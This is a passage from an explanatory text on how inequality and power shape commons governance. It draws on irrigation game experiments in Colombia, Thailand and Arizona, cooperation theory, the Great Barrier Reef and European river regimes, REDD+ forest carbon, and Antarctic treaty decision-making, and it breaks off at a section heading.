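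Surveys of irrigation systems mostly show that cooperation is worse where inequality is greater. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson cite a comparison by Shui Yan Tang of 27 systems from published case studies. Members both maintained the system well and obeyed the rules in 17 percent of systems with large income differences, 75 percent of those with moderate differences and 89 percent of those with small differences. Tang warned against reading too much into this, since many other case studies did not record how unequal incomes were.

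A study of 123 projects in northern Pakistan found a U-shaped pattern, with maintenance worst at middling levels of inequality. Olson's argument could explain the upper end, where one household may own enough land to benefit from repairing a canal on its own. At middling levels, the largest owner may have too little land to justify paying for everyone but be rich enough to make the others resentful.

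Better opportunities elsewhere tended to weaken cooperation. In south India, canals were in worse condition where villages had better links to towns, such as a bus service or a telephone. That does not show who had stopped working on the canals, since labourers can take jobs in town too.

### Five villagers on a paper canal

On a real canal, the families at the head may also have arrived first or have relatives on the committee, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate. A game solves this by assigning positions at random. *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2012) reports on a pencil-and-paper game played in three Colombian and three Thai villages in 2007, and with students in Bogotá and Bangkok a year later. The 160 participants played in 32 groups of five.

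The players held positions A to E along an imaginary canal. In each round, everyone received 10 tokens and decided how many to invest in the canal. The group's total investment determined how much water the canal carried. A total of 10 tokens or fewer produced no water, 21 to 25 tokens produced 40 units, and the maximum was 100 units. Player A then took as much water as they wanted, B chose from what remained, and so on down to E. Each unit of water was worth the same as a token the player had kept. The players could not talk or see one another's individual choices, but each could see how much water was left when their turn came.

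If all the players were purely selfish, A would take all the water, so the others would have no reason to invest, and A's own 10 tokens would not be enough to produce any water. Everyone would keep 10 tokens, for a group total of 50, compared with a best possible total of 104. Over the first ten rounds the groups averaged 72, about two fifths of the way from the selfish result to the best one.

Players at both ends of the canal invested similar amounts in those rounds, but A and B took significantly more water than D and E. On average, E put more into the canal than they got back. Janssen and colleagues compared the upstream players to the "stationary bandit" in Olson's later work on dictatorship. A roving bandit steals everything because someone else will rob the village next week. A stationary bandit, who settles down and rules the village, does better by taking a regular share, since people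 who keep part of the harvest will plant again. The upstream players likewise took more than an equal share but left enough to keep the others investing.

A bandit of this kind would still take much more than an equal share. When A took no more than a fifth of the water, the group invested an average of 22.6 tokens in the next round, enough to produce 40 units of water. When A took half or more, the group invested 17.7 tokens, enough for only 20 units. A fifth of 40 is 8 and half of 20 is 10, so on this rough calculation A would still do slightly better in later rounds by taking half, despite the group's retaliation, while the other four would share 10 units instead of 32. Part of the difference in investment may also reflect groups that were already cooperating badly, which led their A players to take more water.

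Villagers in position E, at the tail, took only 73 percent of the water that reached them, while students in that position took all of it. In interviews afterwards, some villagers said that there are always people further downstream, or that the trees and birds might need the last of the water. Bargaining strength cannot explain this restraint, since nobody below E could reward or punish it.

### Voting for a fairer rule

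After ten rounds the groups voted on three ways of sharing the water more equally, and then played ten more rounds under the winning rule.

| Rule | Groups that chose it | How it worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 22 | Players took turns at the head of the canal | Whoever went first invested more and took most of the water, and the others invested less |
| Quota | 7 | Each player could take a fifth, with a one-in-six chance of an inspection each round | Players shared the water more equally |
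| Random order | 3 | Lots decided the order after everyone had invested | Players kept investing similar amounts |

Earnings became more equal overall but fell from an average of 14.40 tokens per player per round to 13.32. Janssen and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to rotation. Players took turns as the bandit, and those waiting downstream had less reason to invest in someone else's water. But the groups had chosen their own rules and none kept the old one, so some of the decline might have happened without the change.

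The quota came closest to letting a group sanction its strongest member. An inspector who caught a player with too much water took back the excess and a further 6 units. A player who took *e* units too many had an expected gain of (5/6)*e* − 1, which is positive for anything over 1.2 units, so a purely selfish A would have ignored the quota. The rule still made extraction more equal, perhaps because a stated limit and a small risk of a fine made clear to everyone what counted as taking too much. The experimenters provided the inspector, and A could not bribe or dismiss him.

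### Students who could talk

Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011), in *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons*, compared results from Colombia and Thailand with experiments at Arizona State University. In all three places, upstream players took unequal shares, and downstream players revolted if the shares became very lopsided.

Anderies, Janssen and colleagues (2012), in *Environmental variability and collective action*, had 21 groups of five students play one of the Arizona games on computers. The students first exchanged text messages for 40 seconds, then invested in the canal, and then opened and closed their gates for 50 seconds to water a crop. There was not enough water for everyone to grow the best possible crop. If A and B took all they could use, D and E would harvest nothing. The canal's condition fell by 25 percentage points each round unless the players invested,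 and once it fell to 45 percent the canal carried no water.

Players D and E earned less from their crops than the others. They also invested less, but the tokens they saved did not make up for the difference. In the first ten rounds the groups earned an average of about 77 tokens per round, roughly halfway between the 57.5 that selfish players would have earned and the best possible 97.8.

Anderies and colleagues note that in many earlier experiments, people cooperated more when they could talk, even though nobody could enforce their promises. The Arizona game cannot show how much talking helped, because every group could talk and the silent groups in Colombia and Thailand played a different game. But the messages show how differently groups used the opportunity. The group that earned the most in the second ten rounds had quickly settled on five tokens each and agreed that the players downstream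 should also earn something from their crops.

The group that earned the least played under the same conditions. Its player D wrote that 50 cents a round would be enough, and never invested or asked for water. Player E received no water, complained more and more, and stopped investing in some rounds. The canal failed in round 14. The others then invested more but could not get it working again without D. The upstream players had learned about the problem from talking with the group early enough to act, but they still left E without water.

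After the tenth round, the researchers made either the water supply or the decay of the canal unpredictable. Groups whose crop earnings had been more unequal in the first half tended to earn less in the second. That fits the idea that resentment weakens a group just before it needs everyone's help, but the evidence is weak because the analysis used ten factors to explain the earnings of 21 groups.

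### Bosses and kings

Users at the tail of a canal have leverage because the water arrives only after people have done some work, whereas a forest or an aquifer may already be available. Elinor Ostrom and three economists examined this difference in an experiment in which one player sometimes had more power than the others.

In *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, Cox, Ostrom and colleagues (2012) paired each provision game with an appropriation game that allowed exactly the same final divisions of the money. In the provision game, players started with their own money and decided how much to put into a common fund. In the appropriation game, the money started in the common fund and players decided how much to take out.

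In the basic version of the game, all players had equal power. In the "boss" version, one player moved last, after seeing what the others had done. In the "king" version, the last player could also take what the others had put into the shared fund or left there.

An invented example shows how much damage a king can do. Suppose four players each have 10 tokens, and each token in the fund pays out 3, which all four share equally. Three players put in everything they have, so the fund is worth 90. A king who leaves it alone gets 22.5 from the fund and keeps his own 10, for a total of 32.5. A king who takes the 30 tokens instead ends up with 40, which is 7.5 more, but the others are left with nothing and the group's total falls from 100 to 40.

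The provision and appropriation games were about equally efficient when players had equal power. When power was unequal, players wasted significantly more of the possible gains in the appropriation game, where the money starts in the common fund. People who care only about themselves, or only about how fair the final division is, should behave the same way in both games. Cox and colleagues could explain the result if people respond to how others have treated them. Putting 5 tokens into a fund looks generous, while taking 5 out and leaving 5 looks greedy, even though both leave the player with 5 tokens and the fund with 5. A boss or king who has just watched the others take money may feel entitled to do the same.

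This suggests that a powerful last mover is a greater danger to an existing resource than to one that people have to build together. It may also partly explain why the tail-enders' labour protects them. Their work is useful, but it is also a visible contribution that the head-enders may feel some obligation to reciprocate.

### How inequality can prevent or support cooperation

People who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation by rewarding it and withholding help from those who cheat. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied how this changes when some people have more to give than others, or achieve more with what they give. They found that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but that some inequality in resources can be necessary for cooperation when people differ in productivity.

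A simple two-player version shows why. In each round the players receive fixed amounts that add up to 100, and each decides whether to put the money into a joint project. Each unit from the more productive player becomes 1.9 units, each unit from the less productive player becomes 1.3, and they split the proceeds equally. A player therefore gets back less than one unit for each unit contributed, and would earn more in any single round by keeping the money and still sharing the proceeds of the other's contribution.

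Both can still cooperate if each expects the other to stop for good after being cheated. Suppose player 1 receives *e*₁, player 2 receives *e*₂, their productivities are *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the chance of another round is *d*. Player 1 will keep cooperating if

*d* × *r*₂*e*₂ ≥ (2 − *r*₁) × *e*₁,

and the same must hold for player 2 with the numbers swapped. The left side grows with what the other player contributes and with the chance of meeting again. The right side is the temptation to keep one's own money, which grows with the amount a player has and shrinks with productivity.

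| More productive player has | Less productive player has | Each receives if both contribute | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 80 | 37% |
| 70 | 30 | 86 | 18% |
| 30 | 70 | 74 | 86% |
| 95 | 5 | 93.5 | Cooperation impossible |

If the chance of another round is 30 percent, the players can cooperate when the more productive player gets 70 percent of the money, but not when they split it equally. Under an equal split, the less productive player is too tempted to keep the money, because the share is large and contributing it brings that player too little benefit. Giving that player an even larger share makes the problem much worse.

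The joint project would produce the most in the last row, but the richer player would contribute 95 and get back 93.5, so no threat can make contributing worthwhile. Like the head-ender who can grow the whole harvest alone, the richer player gains nothing from the agreement. Full cooperation is possible only if both players receive at least as much from it as they would by keeping their money, however likely they are to meet again.

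Hauser and colleagues tested their predictions by having people play a two-person game online. Total earnings were highest when the more productive player also had more money, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive player had more.

This is a narrow defence of inequality. In the 70–30 example, the richer player controls more of the investment, but both players end up with 86 because they share the proceeds equally. The result does not support the kind of inequality found in a forest committee whose leading members buy most of the cheap timber. Productivity is also fixed in the game, while on a farm it depends partly on past advantages. A landowner may get more out of a canal because of better soil and a tractor, and a rule of giving more to whoever is already productive could be used to justify widening that lead.

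### What a few dollars and an afternoon leave out

The villagers in Colombia and Thailand played for about three hours and typically earned one or two days' wages. The Arizona students earned an average of $21.66, including $5 for turning up. A player who stopped investing to punish an upstream neighbour lost only a few tokens. Players may therefore have been more willing to retaliate than farmers who depend on the crop. But farmers who have been neighbours for decades can damage one another's reputations in ways that strangers in a computer room cannot.

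Earnings from one round also gave players no advantage in the next. Player A received the same 10 tokens as everyone else, however much water A had taken before. On a real canal, a farmer who gets most of the water one year can buy a pump, lend money to a neighbour or pay for a permanent dam the next. A small advantage may grow until the other farmers have nothing left to withhold, but players in the irrigation games could not build on their earnings in this way.

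The games also left out some important bargaining tools. The Arizona students could not make threats or promise side payments in their messages. These rules protected the weaker players from intimidation, but they also prevented A from paying the others to work. In Colombia, Thailand and Arizona, only the inspector under the quota rule could fine anyone. Tail-enders could withhold their contributions, but the games did not test whether they would dare to punish an upstream player who could retaliate more severely.

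Drawing lots for positions also has a drawback. A student who becomes player A by luck has little reason to feel entitled to the water, but a family whose grandparents dug the canal may feel it has earned the first turn. Farmers at the tail end of the canal may agree, and accept a share they would have rejected in a game.

Running the games with real irrigators addresses some of these problems. Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 60 rice farmers in northern Bangladesh, a drought-prone area that depends on groundwater, to study how the rules of a shared irrigation scheme affect inequality between farmers who draw water one after another. These farmers already knew the crop and the risk of drought, but the game didn't put their own crops at risk. On a real canal, a tail-end farmer who skips the spring repairs to protest an unfair share risks a season's rice in the hope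 that the farmers upstream will give way first.

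## The Great Barrier Reef, European rivers and tropical forest carbon

The Great Barrier Reef covers about 348,000 square kilometres off the coast of Queensland, roughly the area of Germany. A national agency, the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority, manages the park, while the state of Queensland controls much of what happens on the land beside it. Australia's national government reports on the Reef's condition to UNESCO, the United Nations cultural organisation, because it is a World Heritage site.

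Ostrom's answer to local tyranny should have a good chance of working here, since almost every authority has another above it. But power is harder to trace than on a canal, where the farmer nearest the river clearly has the advantage. The person who decides a question about the Reef may be a minister, an official reading a planning application or a lobbyist, and the written rules may mention only the minister.

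### Making rules, applying them and describing the problem

In 2019 Morrison, Adger and colleagues argued in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* that researchers had studied the structure of polycentric systems far more closely than the power inside them. They defined power as the uneven capacity of different actors to influence the goals, process and outcomes of governance, and distinguished three types.

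| Type | What it consists of | Example on the Reef | Where researchers can look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power by design | Formal authority to make rules, tax and distribute money | The national government sets conservation rules by law, in agreement with Queensland | Laws, budgets and staff numbers |
| Pragmatic power | Discretion in interpreting, applying and monitoring the rules | Officials aligned with industry avoid using rules that would restrict new threats | Long interviews and observation of daily work |
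| Framing power | Influence over how people describe a problem and what they consider reasonable | Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media present regulation as a brake on the economy | Key texts, lobbying and changes in expert opinion |

One type of power can produce another. Morrison and colleagues say that the economic argument against regulation created public demand for repealing state and national laws, so influence over the debate led to changes in the formal rules. Like counter-power, framing power is easy to overuse as an explanation, since voters who live near a coal port may want the jobs regardless of what they read in the newspapers.

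Morrison and colleagues cite 2018 work by Prakash Kashwan and colleagues for the view that studying power gives new ideas and resources to both the people who build institutions and the people who study them. Most critical institutionalists are less optimistic about deliberate design.

### How the Reef's protection weakened

Tiffany Morrison of James Cook University in Queensland followed the reef's governance regime over four decades in *Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef* (2017). She drew on interviews, official records, her own observation of meetings, and figures on population, employment and the economy. The material included 32 interviews and 231 audits, reviews and similar documents. She found that the regime developed a robust polycentric structure between 1975 and 2011, with arrangements to deal with threats from the sea, the land and the global climate. From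 2005 onward, however, it went through at least ten types of change that put its effectiveness at risk.

Some of these changes encouraged what Morrison calls drift, in which a regime fails to adapt to a major shift in its circumstances. For example, if the number of building proposals doubles while the budget stays level, there is half as much money to examine each one. Other changes were deliberate and threatened conversion, in which the regime ends up serving different goals. The table lists the main events from Morrison's research.

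| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1970s | National law creates the marine park and its Authority, and a 1979 agreement commits the national and Queensland governments to work together |
| 1981 | The Reef becomes a World Heritage site |
| 2004 | The Authority divides the park into eight types of zone after long public consultation, and the process wins 19 awards |
| Mid-2000s | The national environment minister gains more control over the Authority, and a mining boom changes the region |
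| 2012 | A new policy has developers near the Reef pay into a fund for water quality |
| 2013 | Queensland repeals laws on coasts and river catchments |
| 2014 | Australia repeals national climate laws, and UNESCO considers placing the Reef on its list of sites "In Danger" |
| 2015 | After the government releases a long-term plan for the Reef, UNESCO decides against listing it for the time being |

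The marine park, the Authority and the World Heritage listing all remained in place during these years. *The Great Barrier Reef's safety net is becoming more complex* (Morrison, 2017) describes governments that kept announcing new laws, funds and plans while gradually weakening existing ones. Anyone who counted the authorities and programmes would have seen a stable or even growing regime.

There were signs of weakness in staffing, funding and independence. Since the 1990s, Australia has had one of the sharpest declines among rich countries in staff at national environment authorities. Core funding across the agencies did not keep pace with costs. According to The Conversation, which published Morrison's summary, the Authority's resources levelled off in the decade after 2005. The joint forum of national and state ministers, which had existed since 1979, shrank to a working relationship between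 two environment ministers.

The new policy of charging developers supported projects to improve water quality, but it weakened an older safeguard by making it easier to get permission to build. The national environment department both approved the developments and oversaw the fund that received the money. Morrison found no evidence of corruption, but she pointed out that nothing in the policy limited undue influence by industry and that most people would see a conflict of interest.

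Counting the authorities in a regime can mislead. Suppose any one of five authorities can block a harmful port, and each has an even chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the port has a 1 in 32 chance of going ahead. If one minister gains control of three of them, those three decide as one and the chance rises to 1 in 8, even though the regime still formally has five authorities.

The condition of the coral is a poor test of this argument, because mass bleaching comes from hot water and an honest, well-funded park agency could not have prevented it alone. What happened to the laws, budgets and decisions that Australian governments controlled is better evidence. Evans and Ban (2014), in *Keeping the 'Great' in the Great Barrier Reef*, had already found that the institutions fitted the marine park well but not the neighbouring coast, where farming and construction affect the water.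 The Reef is weaker evidence of elite capture than the timber sales in Nepal, because Morrison tracked how well the regime worked but did not calculate who gained from its decline or by how much.

### Who worked with whom

*Building blocks of polycentric governance* (Morrison, Bodin and colleagues, 2023) later tried to measure these changes by reconstructing the regime's network of relationships in 1980, 2005 and 2015, although it sometimes gives the middle date as 2000. The network links 13 types of actor, such as local governments and industry associations, to eight issues and two decision-making bodies: the ministers' forum and UNESCO's World Heritage Committee, which consists of 21 national governments.

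The researchers looked for 17 small patterns, such as two actors who attend the same forum and also work together directly. For each date, they generated 10,000 random networks with the same number of links as the real one. A pattern that appeared more often in the real network than in at least 95 percent of the random ones was unlikely to have arisen by chance.

Cooperation among actors in the same forum was high in 1980 and even stronger by 2015. But by 2015, coordination failures between actors who attended different forums were more common than chance would explain, even when the two forums dealt with connected issues. For example, the World Heritage Committee had taken up coastal development, while the ministers dealt with the biodiversity that such development affects. Morrison, Bodin and colleagues concluded that new forums had brought in more participants and more specialised attention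 but had weakened the system's ability to resolve conflicts.

Part of this result may come from how the networks were built. The Committee became an active forum for Reef disputes only in the last of the three networks, so a gap between forums had little opportunity to appear earlier. The networks also show who worked with whom rather than whose preferences prevailed, and they give a link between two small organisations the same weight as one between the Authority and a government.

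The paper's account of the Authority is more useful for that. The researchers treated it as a participant instead of a decision-making body because ministers constrained its decisions. They say it failed to use a legal power to manage activities at the edge of the park and was constrained in how it used its latest bleaching report before the 2022 national election. The agency at the centre of the regime could therefore keep its name, its governing law and its many partners while a minister gained more say over what it did.

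### UNESCO's warnings, from 2014 to 2026

The national government was supposed to be one of the larger units protecting the Reef from local pressure, but it had repealed its own climate laws. That left UNESCO, whose main threat was to put the Reef on the "In Danger" list. Listing a site publicizes its need for corrective action but does not give UNESCO control over it.

This threat seems to have had some effect. Australia produced its long-term plan, Reef 2050, after UNESCO began considering a listing, and Morrison counts steering by international organisations among the causes of the regime's later realignment. But the plan barely mentioned human-caused climate change. In 2016 Australia also successfully lobbied UNESCO to remove all Australian sites, including the Reef, from a report on climate change and tourism.

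Morrison wrote in 2017 that a listing seemed inevitable without real reform, but the Reef has not been listed. In 2021, UNESCO's World Heritage Centre and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which advises the Committee, recommended listing it. The Committee declined, and SBS's *Not declaring the Great Barrier Reef as 'in danger'*, an opinion piece, complained that it had ignored a recommendation based on the work of Australian scientists. UNSW's *The Great Barrier Reef is changing* says that Australia successfully opposed the listing. The Committee's members are governments, and some may hesitate to set a precedent that another committee could apply to their own sites.

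The Committee kept the Reef off the list again in July 2025 but ordered a full review for the following year. According to the Australian Marine Conservation Society (AMCS, 2025), UNESCO found Australia falling short on cutting emissions, improving water quality, preparing for disasters such as mass bleaching, and managing fisheries sustainably. The Queensland Government's *Great Barrier Reef World Heritage Listing* page confirms that the Committee requested further measures and an updated report by February 2026.

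The Committee again decided against listing the Reef as "In Danger" at its meeting in Busan, South Korea, in July 2026. The marine park agency, now known as the Reef Authority, welcomed the decision's recognition of closer cooperation between the national and Queensland governments. AMCS instead stressed the decision's acknowledgement that the criteria for an "In Danger" listing remained relevant. Australia must send a progress report on water quality by December 2028 and a full report on the Reef's condition a year later. The Queensland Government's *UNESCO draft decision recognises progress protecting the Great Barrier Reef* (2026) linked the favourable draft to the state's record budget of A$330.5 million for the Reef in 2026–27.

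All three organisations have an interest in how the public interprets the decision. The money and cooperation are real gains, and the repeated threat of a listing probably helped to produce them. But the lasting systems Ostrom studied had penalties that rose with repeated offences, whereas UNESCO has spent twelve years issuing warnings and requesting reports without listing the Reef as in danger. The Reef suffered six mass bleaching events in nine years, including one in 2024 and another in 2025. Local governments can reduce the water pollution and overfishing that put further stress on damaged coral, though they cannot cool the ocean.

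### Farmers and officials on Europe's rivers

The European Union has more authority over its members than UNESCO has over Australia. Its Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, requires member states to bring their waters into good condition and to write a management plan for each river basin every six years. If higher levels of government can correct local domination anywhere, they should be able to do it here.

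Morrison and colleagues, drawing on research from the Netherlands, describe local officials aligned with farming interests who used their discretion to weaken standards and avoid fully applying the Directive's main principles. An official applying the law to a particular river can do this without openly breaking any rule. For example, if a stream carries too much fertiliser, the official may set a modest target or accept a farmer's argument that a stricter one would cost too much.

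Farming groups also influenced what people argued about. They presented the Directive as interference by distant bureaucrats in Brussels, which helped keep local discussions on water quality and away from who could take how much water. Large irrigators have good reason to prefer discussing pollution to discussing pumping limits.

Discretion can also be useful, as it was when villagers in Zimbabwe debated whether the poorest should pay for the pump. A local official may know that a general standard makes little sense for a particular ditch. *Disentangling Puzzles of Spatial Scales and Participation in Environmental Governance*, a study of the Directive, sets out two rival hypotheses about polycentric systems. They may be more effective because they adapt better, or less effective because coordination takes so many resources.

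As with exemptions from the water fees, researchers could tell sensible adaptation from capture by checking who benefits. Exceptions would suggest local knowledge if they covered streams with unusual soil or flow, and farmers' influence if they covered streams beside the largest farms regardless of soil.

People can also get around a rule written to stop them from holding on to power, as happened in Brazil's river basin committees. Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems*, explain that members could represent a sector for only two years. Well-connected members arranged to represent another sector when their term ended. This kept other people out, but it also preserved experience that the committees would have lost. A new member may be more representative than the old one but know less about the basin, such as which reservoir runs dry first.

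In both cases, the higher authority had written a reasonable rule but relied on people lower down to carry it out, and some of them had other loyalties. Ostrom's reply assumes that the larger unit can help the weak, but that help has to pass through officials and committees that the strong already influence.

### Who owns the carbon in a forest?

REDD+, short for Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation, is a UN-backed scheme to reward developing countries for keeping carbon in their forests. Suppose a district would normally lose 100 hectares of forest a year but loses only 60. A buyer can then pay for the carbon in the 40 hectares saved. The villagers who stopped clearing the land, the government that owns it and the company that arranged the sale may each expect the money.

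Andersson and colleagues surveyed villages in six tropical countries and found that the state legally owned nearly 92 percent of the land that households reported, but individuals controlled over 97 percent of it in practice. More than 80 percent of forest income came from state-owned forests. A family that has gathered food from a forest for generations may have no document to show a carbon buyer.

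Communally owned land scored 0.95 and state land 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that people feel sure of keeping their land for at least 25 years. Overall, people felt less secure about keeping forested land than farmland. A villager who doubts that the forest will still be available in ten years has less reason to protect it, and may even clear it to strengthen a claim.

According to Morrison and colleagues, national governments, local elites and foreign "carbon entrepreneurs" have exploited insecure land rights to capture carbon rights and benefits, bypassing safeguards for indigenous communities. As with hunting revenue in Tanzania, some of those capturing the benefits are at the higher levels of governance.

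The World Bank, the UN's REDD programme and large non-governmental organisations influence the scheme from offices in Washington, Geneva and London before any money reaches a forest. They set objectives and choose where to work. In Indonesia, powerful organisations gained influence by controlling the flow of information between levels of government, which smaller groups lacked the resources to do. If a village learns about a carbon project only from its promoter, it has to rely on the promoter's figures when it bargains.

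Andersson and colleagues surveyed villages before REDD+ activities began there, so their data show who was vulnerable, not how the scheme affected them. As the researchers expected, villages with more unequal wealth had less secure land rights overall. But richer households did not generally feel more secure than their poorer neighbours, and in Brazil they felt less secure. By 2018, payments tied to proven reductions in emissions had barely begun, so much of the early contest was over rights to money that people hoped would come.

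Weaker groups could also use the scheme for their own purposes. Local organisations in Indonesia used its design to seek more secure land rights for indigenous groups, much as the Bolivian farmers in de Koning's study used a forest plan in place of a land title. If those rights hold, they may be worth more to a community than a share of the carbon payments, because the community can also invoke them when someone wants the land for a plantation or a mine.

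### When a powerful centre helps

Strong actors can use their position to make a polycentric system work. In one version of this, which political scientists call orchestration, a powerful actor steers others through support, delegation or persuasion instead of direct commands. Morrison and colleagues complain that researchers studying power have mostly looked for harm and neglected this kind of steering. Morrison and colleagues had earlier cited Benjamin Sovacool's research on energy and climate policy in Denmark, Brazil, Bangladesh and China. A key element of the successful programmes was a central state willing to tax, regulate and invest in new technology.

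Australia's handling of the Murray–Darling river basin contrasts with its record on the Reef. The basin crosses several states, and farmers there had long taken more water for irrigation than the rivers could sustain. The national government used its obligations under an international wetlands treaty to impose a new law despite the states' political manoeuvring. It could do this partly because the states depended on it for money. More central control overcame resistance that the states might have kept up indefinitely, though it does not guarantee a healthier river.

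The same kind of influence can serve very different ends. In Brazil's dry north-east, technical experts used their control of climate forecasts to limit the power of politicians and businesses on river committees, and favoured cautious water use that protected ecosystems. In the wetter south-east, hydropower companies dominated decisions at the expense of other users. We therefore learn little from knowing that experts or a central agency are in charge unless we also know what they want and who can overrule them.

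Morrison and colleagues suggest matching the structure of governance to the problem. Highly decentralised governance may suit a familiar problem where people agree and have fairly equal power, such as pollution from an identifiable pipe. A more centralised form of polycentric governance may suit a new problem with sharp disagreement and very unequal power, such as climate change. Many authorities would remain, but one or a few would be better able to set the direction and settle disputes. Morrison and colleagues offer this as a question for research and have not tested it.

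Where power is most unequal, the strongest actor is also the one most likely to take over the centre. On the Reef, more ministerial control went along with a weaker Authority, whereas national control on the Murray–Darling restrained the states. *Enabling climate action*, a recent paper on climate and biodiversity policy, warns that polycentric systems may entrench elite capture if nothing balances the power within them, and recommends transparency, accountability and procedural safeguards. The Reef regime drifted despite a good deal of transparency, including annual reports from the Authority from 1976 onward.

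A United States coastal law goes further by also restricting the national government. Since 1972, the government has offered coastal states money to write and run their own coastal programmes. In return, federal agencies must act consistently with those programmes, even when they build something themselves.

Morrison and colleagues also ask whether the weakest actors in a polycentric system should have a veto. A veto could let a forest village refuse a carbon deal that would take away its land rights, but it could also let one farming district block the clean-up of an entire river.

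## Antarctica and the deep seabed

Ostrom's remedy for a local tyrant was a larger unit of government that could overrule him. No government has authority over the states that share Antarctica and the deep seabed, so a powerful state that dislikes the rules can stay out or leave. In Antarctica, a small group of states with the means to work there took charge and admitted others slowly. Almost every state belongs to the body that governs the deep seabed, but the United States has never joined.

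### Who decides in Antarctica

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and three of the claims overlapped. The treaty froze these claims, so a state cannot strengthen its claim by anything it does while the treaty is in force. It also banned military bases, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste.

Any member of the United Nations can join the Antarctic Treaty, but joining does not give it a vote. The "consultative parties" make decisions by consensus, so each of them has a veto. The twelve founders hold that status permanently. Under Article IX, a later member holds it only while it is "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition.

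A country that joins the Antarctic Treaty must do substantial research in Antarctica before it can vote. A poor country must therefore obey rules it cannot vote on until it can pay for ships, aircraft and scientists. The research test applies to every newcomer, much as the rule of one member per household applied to every family in Indian forest groups, but wealth determines who can meet it. Founding members are exempt from the test and would keep their veto even if they closed all their stations.

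The test is defensible. Ostrom thought that the people who use a resource should help make its rules, and states with stations know Antarctica, pay to work there and are the ones whose conduct needs restraining. The argument is weaker for minerals, because if the ice covered valuable deposits, countries that had never worked in Antarctica could fairly ask why the states with stations should keep them.

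### Malaysia's campaign at the United Nations

Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, raised that complaint at the UN General Assembly in 1982. The next year Malaysia, together with Antigua and Barbuda, got Antarctica onto the Assembly's agenda. Malaysian diplomats objected that a self-appointed club was deciding the future of a continent that should belong to everyone.

The consultative parties began negotiating rules for Antarctic mining in 1982. That year, a UN conference adopted a treaty that made deep-seabed minerals the common heritage of humankind, and Malaysia wanted a similar principle for Antarctica. African governments also objected that South Africa, then under apartheid, was a founder with a permanent veto, while no other African state had a vote.

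The consultative parties answered that any state could join, that the treaty had kept the peace, and that replacing it might revive the territorial claims. From 1985 most of them refused to take part in the Assembly's votes on Antarctica. Developing countries had enough votes in the Assembly to win easily, but the Assembly could not make the treaty's members comply.

The Antarctic Treaty had 14 consultative parties at the start of 1983 and 26 by October 1991. India and Brazil gained the status in September 1983, shortly before the first UN debate on Antarctica, and China and Uruguay followed in 1985. Treaty members without a vote began attending the meetings as observers in 1983. Pressure at the UN probably contributed to these changes, although India had sent its first expedition in 1981 and might have qualified anyway.

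Admitting new members also helped the insiders. Once India and China had their own vetoes, they had less reason to support a UN takeover, and Malaysia lost two of its largest potential allies. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 but did not get a vote.

### How the mining ban came about

In 1988 the consultative parties adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under environmental controls. Every state that claimed territory had to ratify it before it could take effect, so a single claimant could stop it. In 1989 Australia and France refused to ratify it and called for a ban. Environmental groups had campaigned hard against the convention, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska that March made their warnings about polar accidents easier to believe. Some Australian ministers also disliked the convention because it could let foreign companies mine in territory Australia claimed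 without guaranteeing Australia royalties.

The consultative parties then negotiated the Protocol on Environmental Protection, which was adopted in Madrid in 1991 and took effect in 1998. It prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. From that year, any consultative party can call a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would then require, among other things, ratification by all 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. This gives each of those states a veto that no state gaining the status later has on its own.

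The United States had resisted a permanent ban and secured a conditional right to withdraw. If states adopt an amendment after such a review and it has not taken effect within three years, any party may leave the Protocol on two years' notice. A state that wanted to mine could then leave lawfully even if one of the 26 had blocked the amendment.

### Restraint that cost little

This gave outsiders a continent without mines or army bases, and they paid nothing for it. By the end of 1989 the General Assembly was also calling for a mining ban, so the two insiders who blocked the convention had done what many outsiders wanted. They were able to block it because the club's rules gave each claimant a veto, which outsiders didn't have.

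But the insiders gave up very little, because nobody had found an Antarctic deposit worth the cost of mining it. Nelson and Agrawal found that African governments handed over control of wildlife more readily where it earned officials little, and the insiders in Antarctica may have given up mining for the same reason. Fishing is a better test of whether they will give up something valuable, because krill and toothfish already sell.

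A separate commission, CCAMLR, has regulated fishing around Antarctica since the early 1980s, and it too decides by consensus. A state that joins its convention can become a full member by doing research or fishing, so a country that fishes there can gain a veto over fishing limits. The commission agreed on a very large reserve in the Ross Sea in 2016 but has created no new one since. Its latest attempt failed when members could not agree on protection for the western Antarctic Peninsula, as Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*. The Hobart meeting also ended without revised fishing rules, while pressure to expand the harvest was growing, according to Heilprin (2026) in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*.

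Requiring consensus favours those who benefit when no agreement is reached. Without agreement, the mining ban stays in place, but fishing also continues in waters that have no reserve. Temporary limits are the most vulnerable because a single objector can end one by refusing to renew it. A rule that had spread the krill catch across several areas lapsed this way in 2024. China and Russia have repeatedly blocked proposed reserves, but a much weaker fishing state could do the same, so these outcomes do not simply reflect the power of the strongest states.

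Admitting more members also makes it harder to adopt new restrictions. Suppose each member independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal. All 12 members of a body would then accept it 54 percent of the time, but all 27 members of a body the current size of the fishing commission would accept it only 25 percent of the time. Real votes are not independent, since allies vote together, but agreement still becomes harder as membership grows. Malaysia's demand for a wider say therefore partly conflicted with the environmentalists' demand for stricter rules.

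### A slower door

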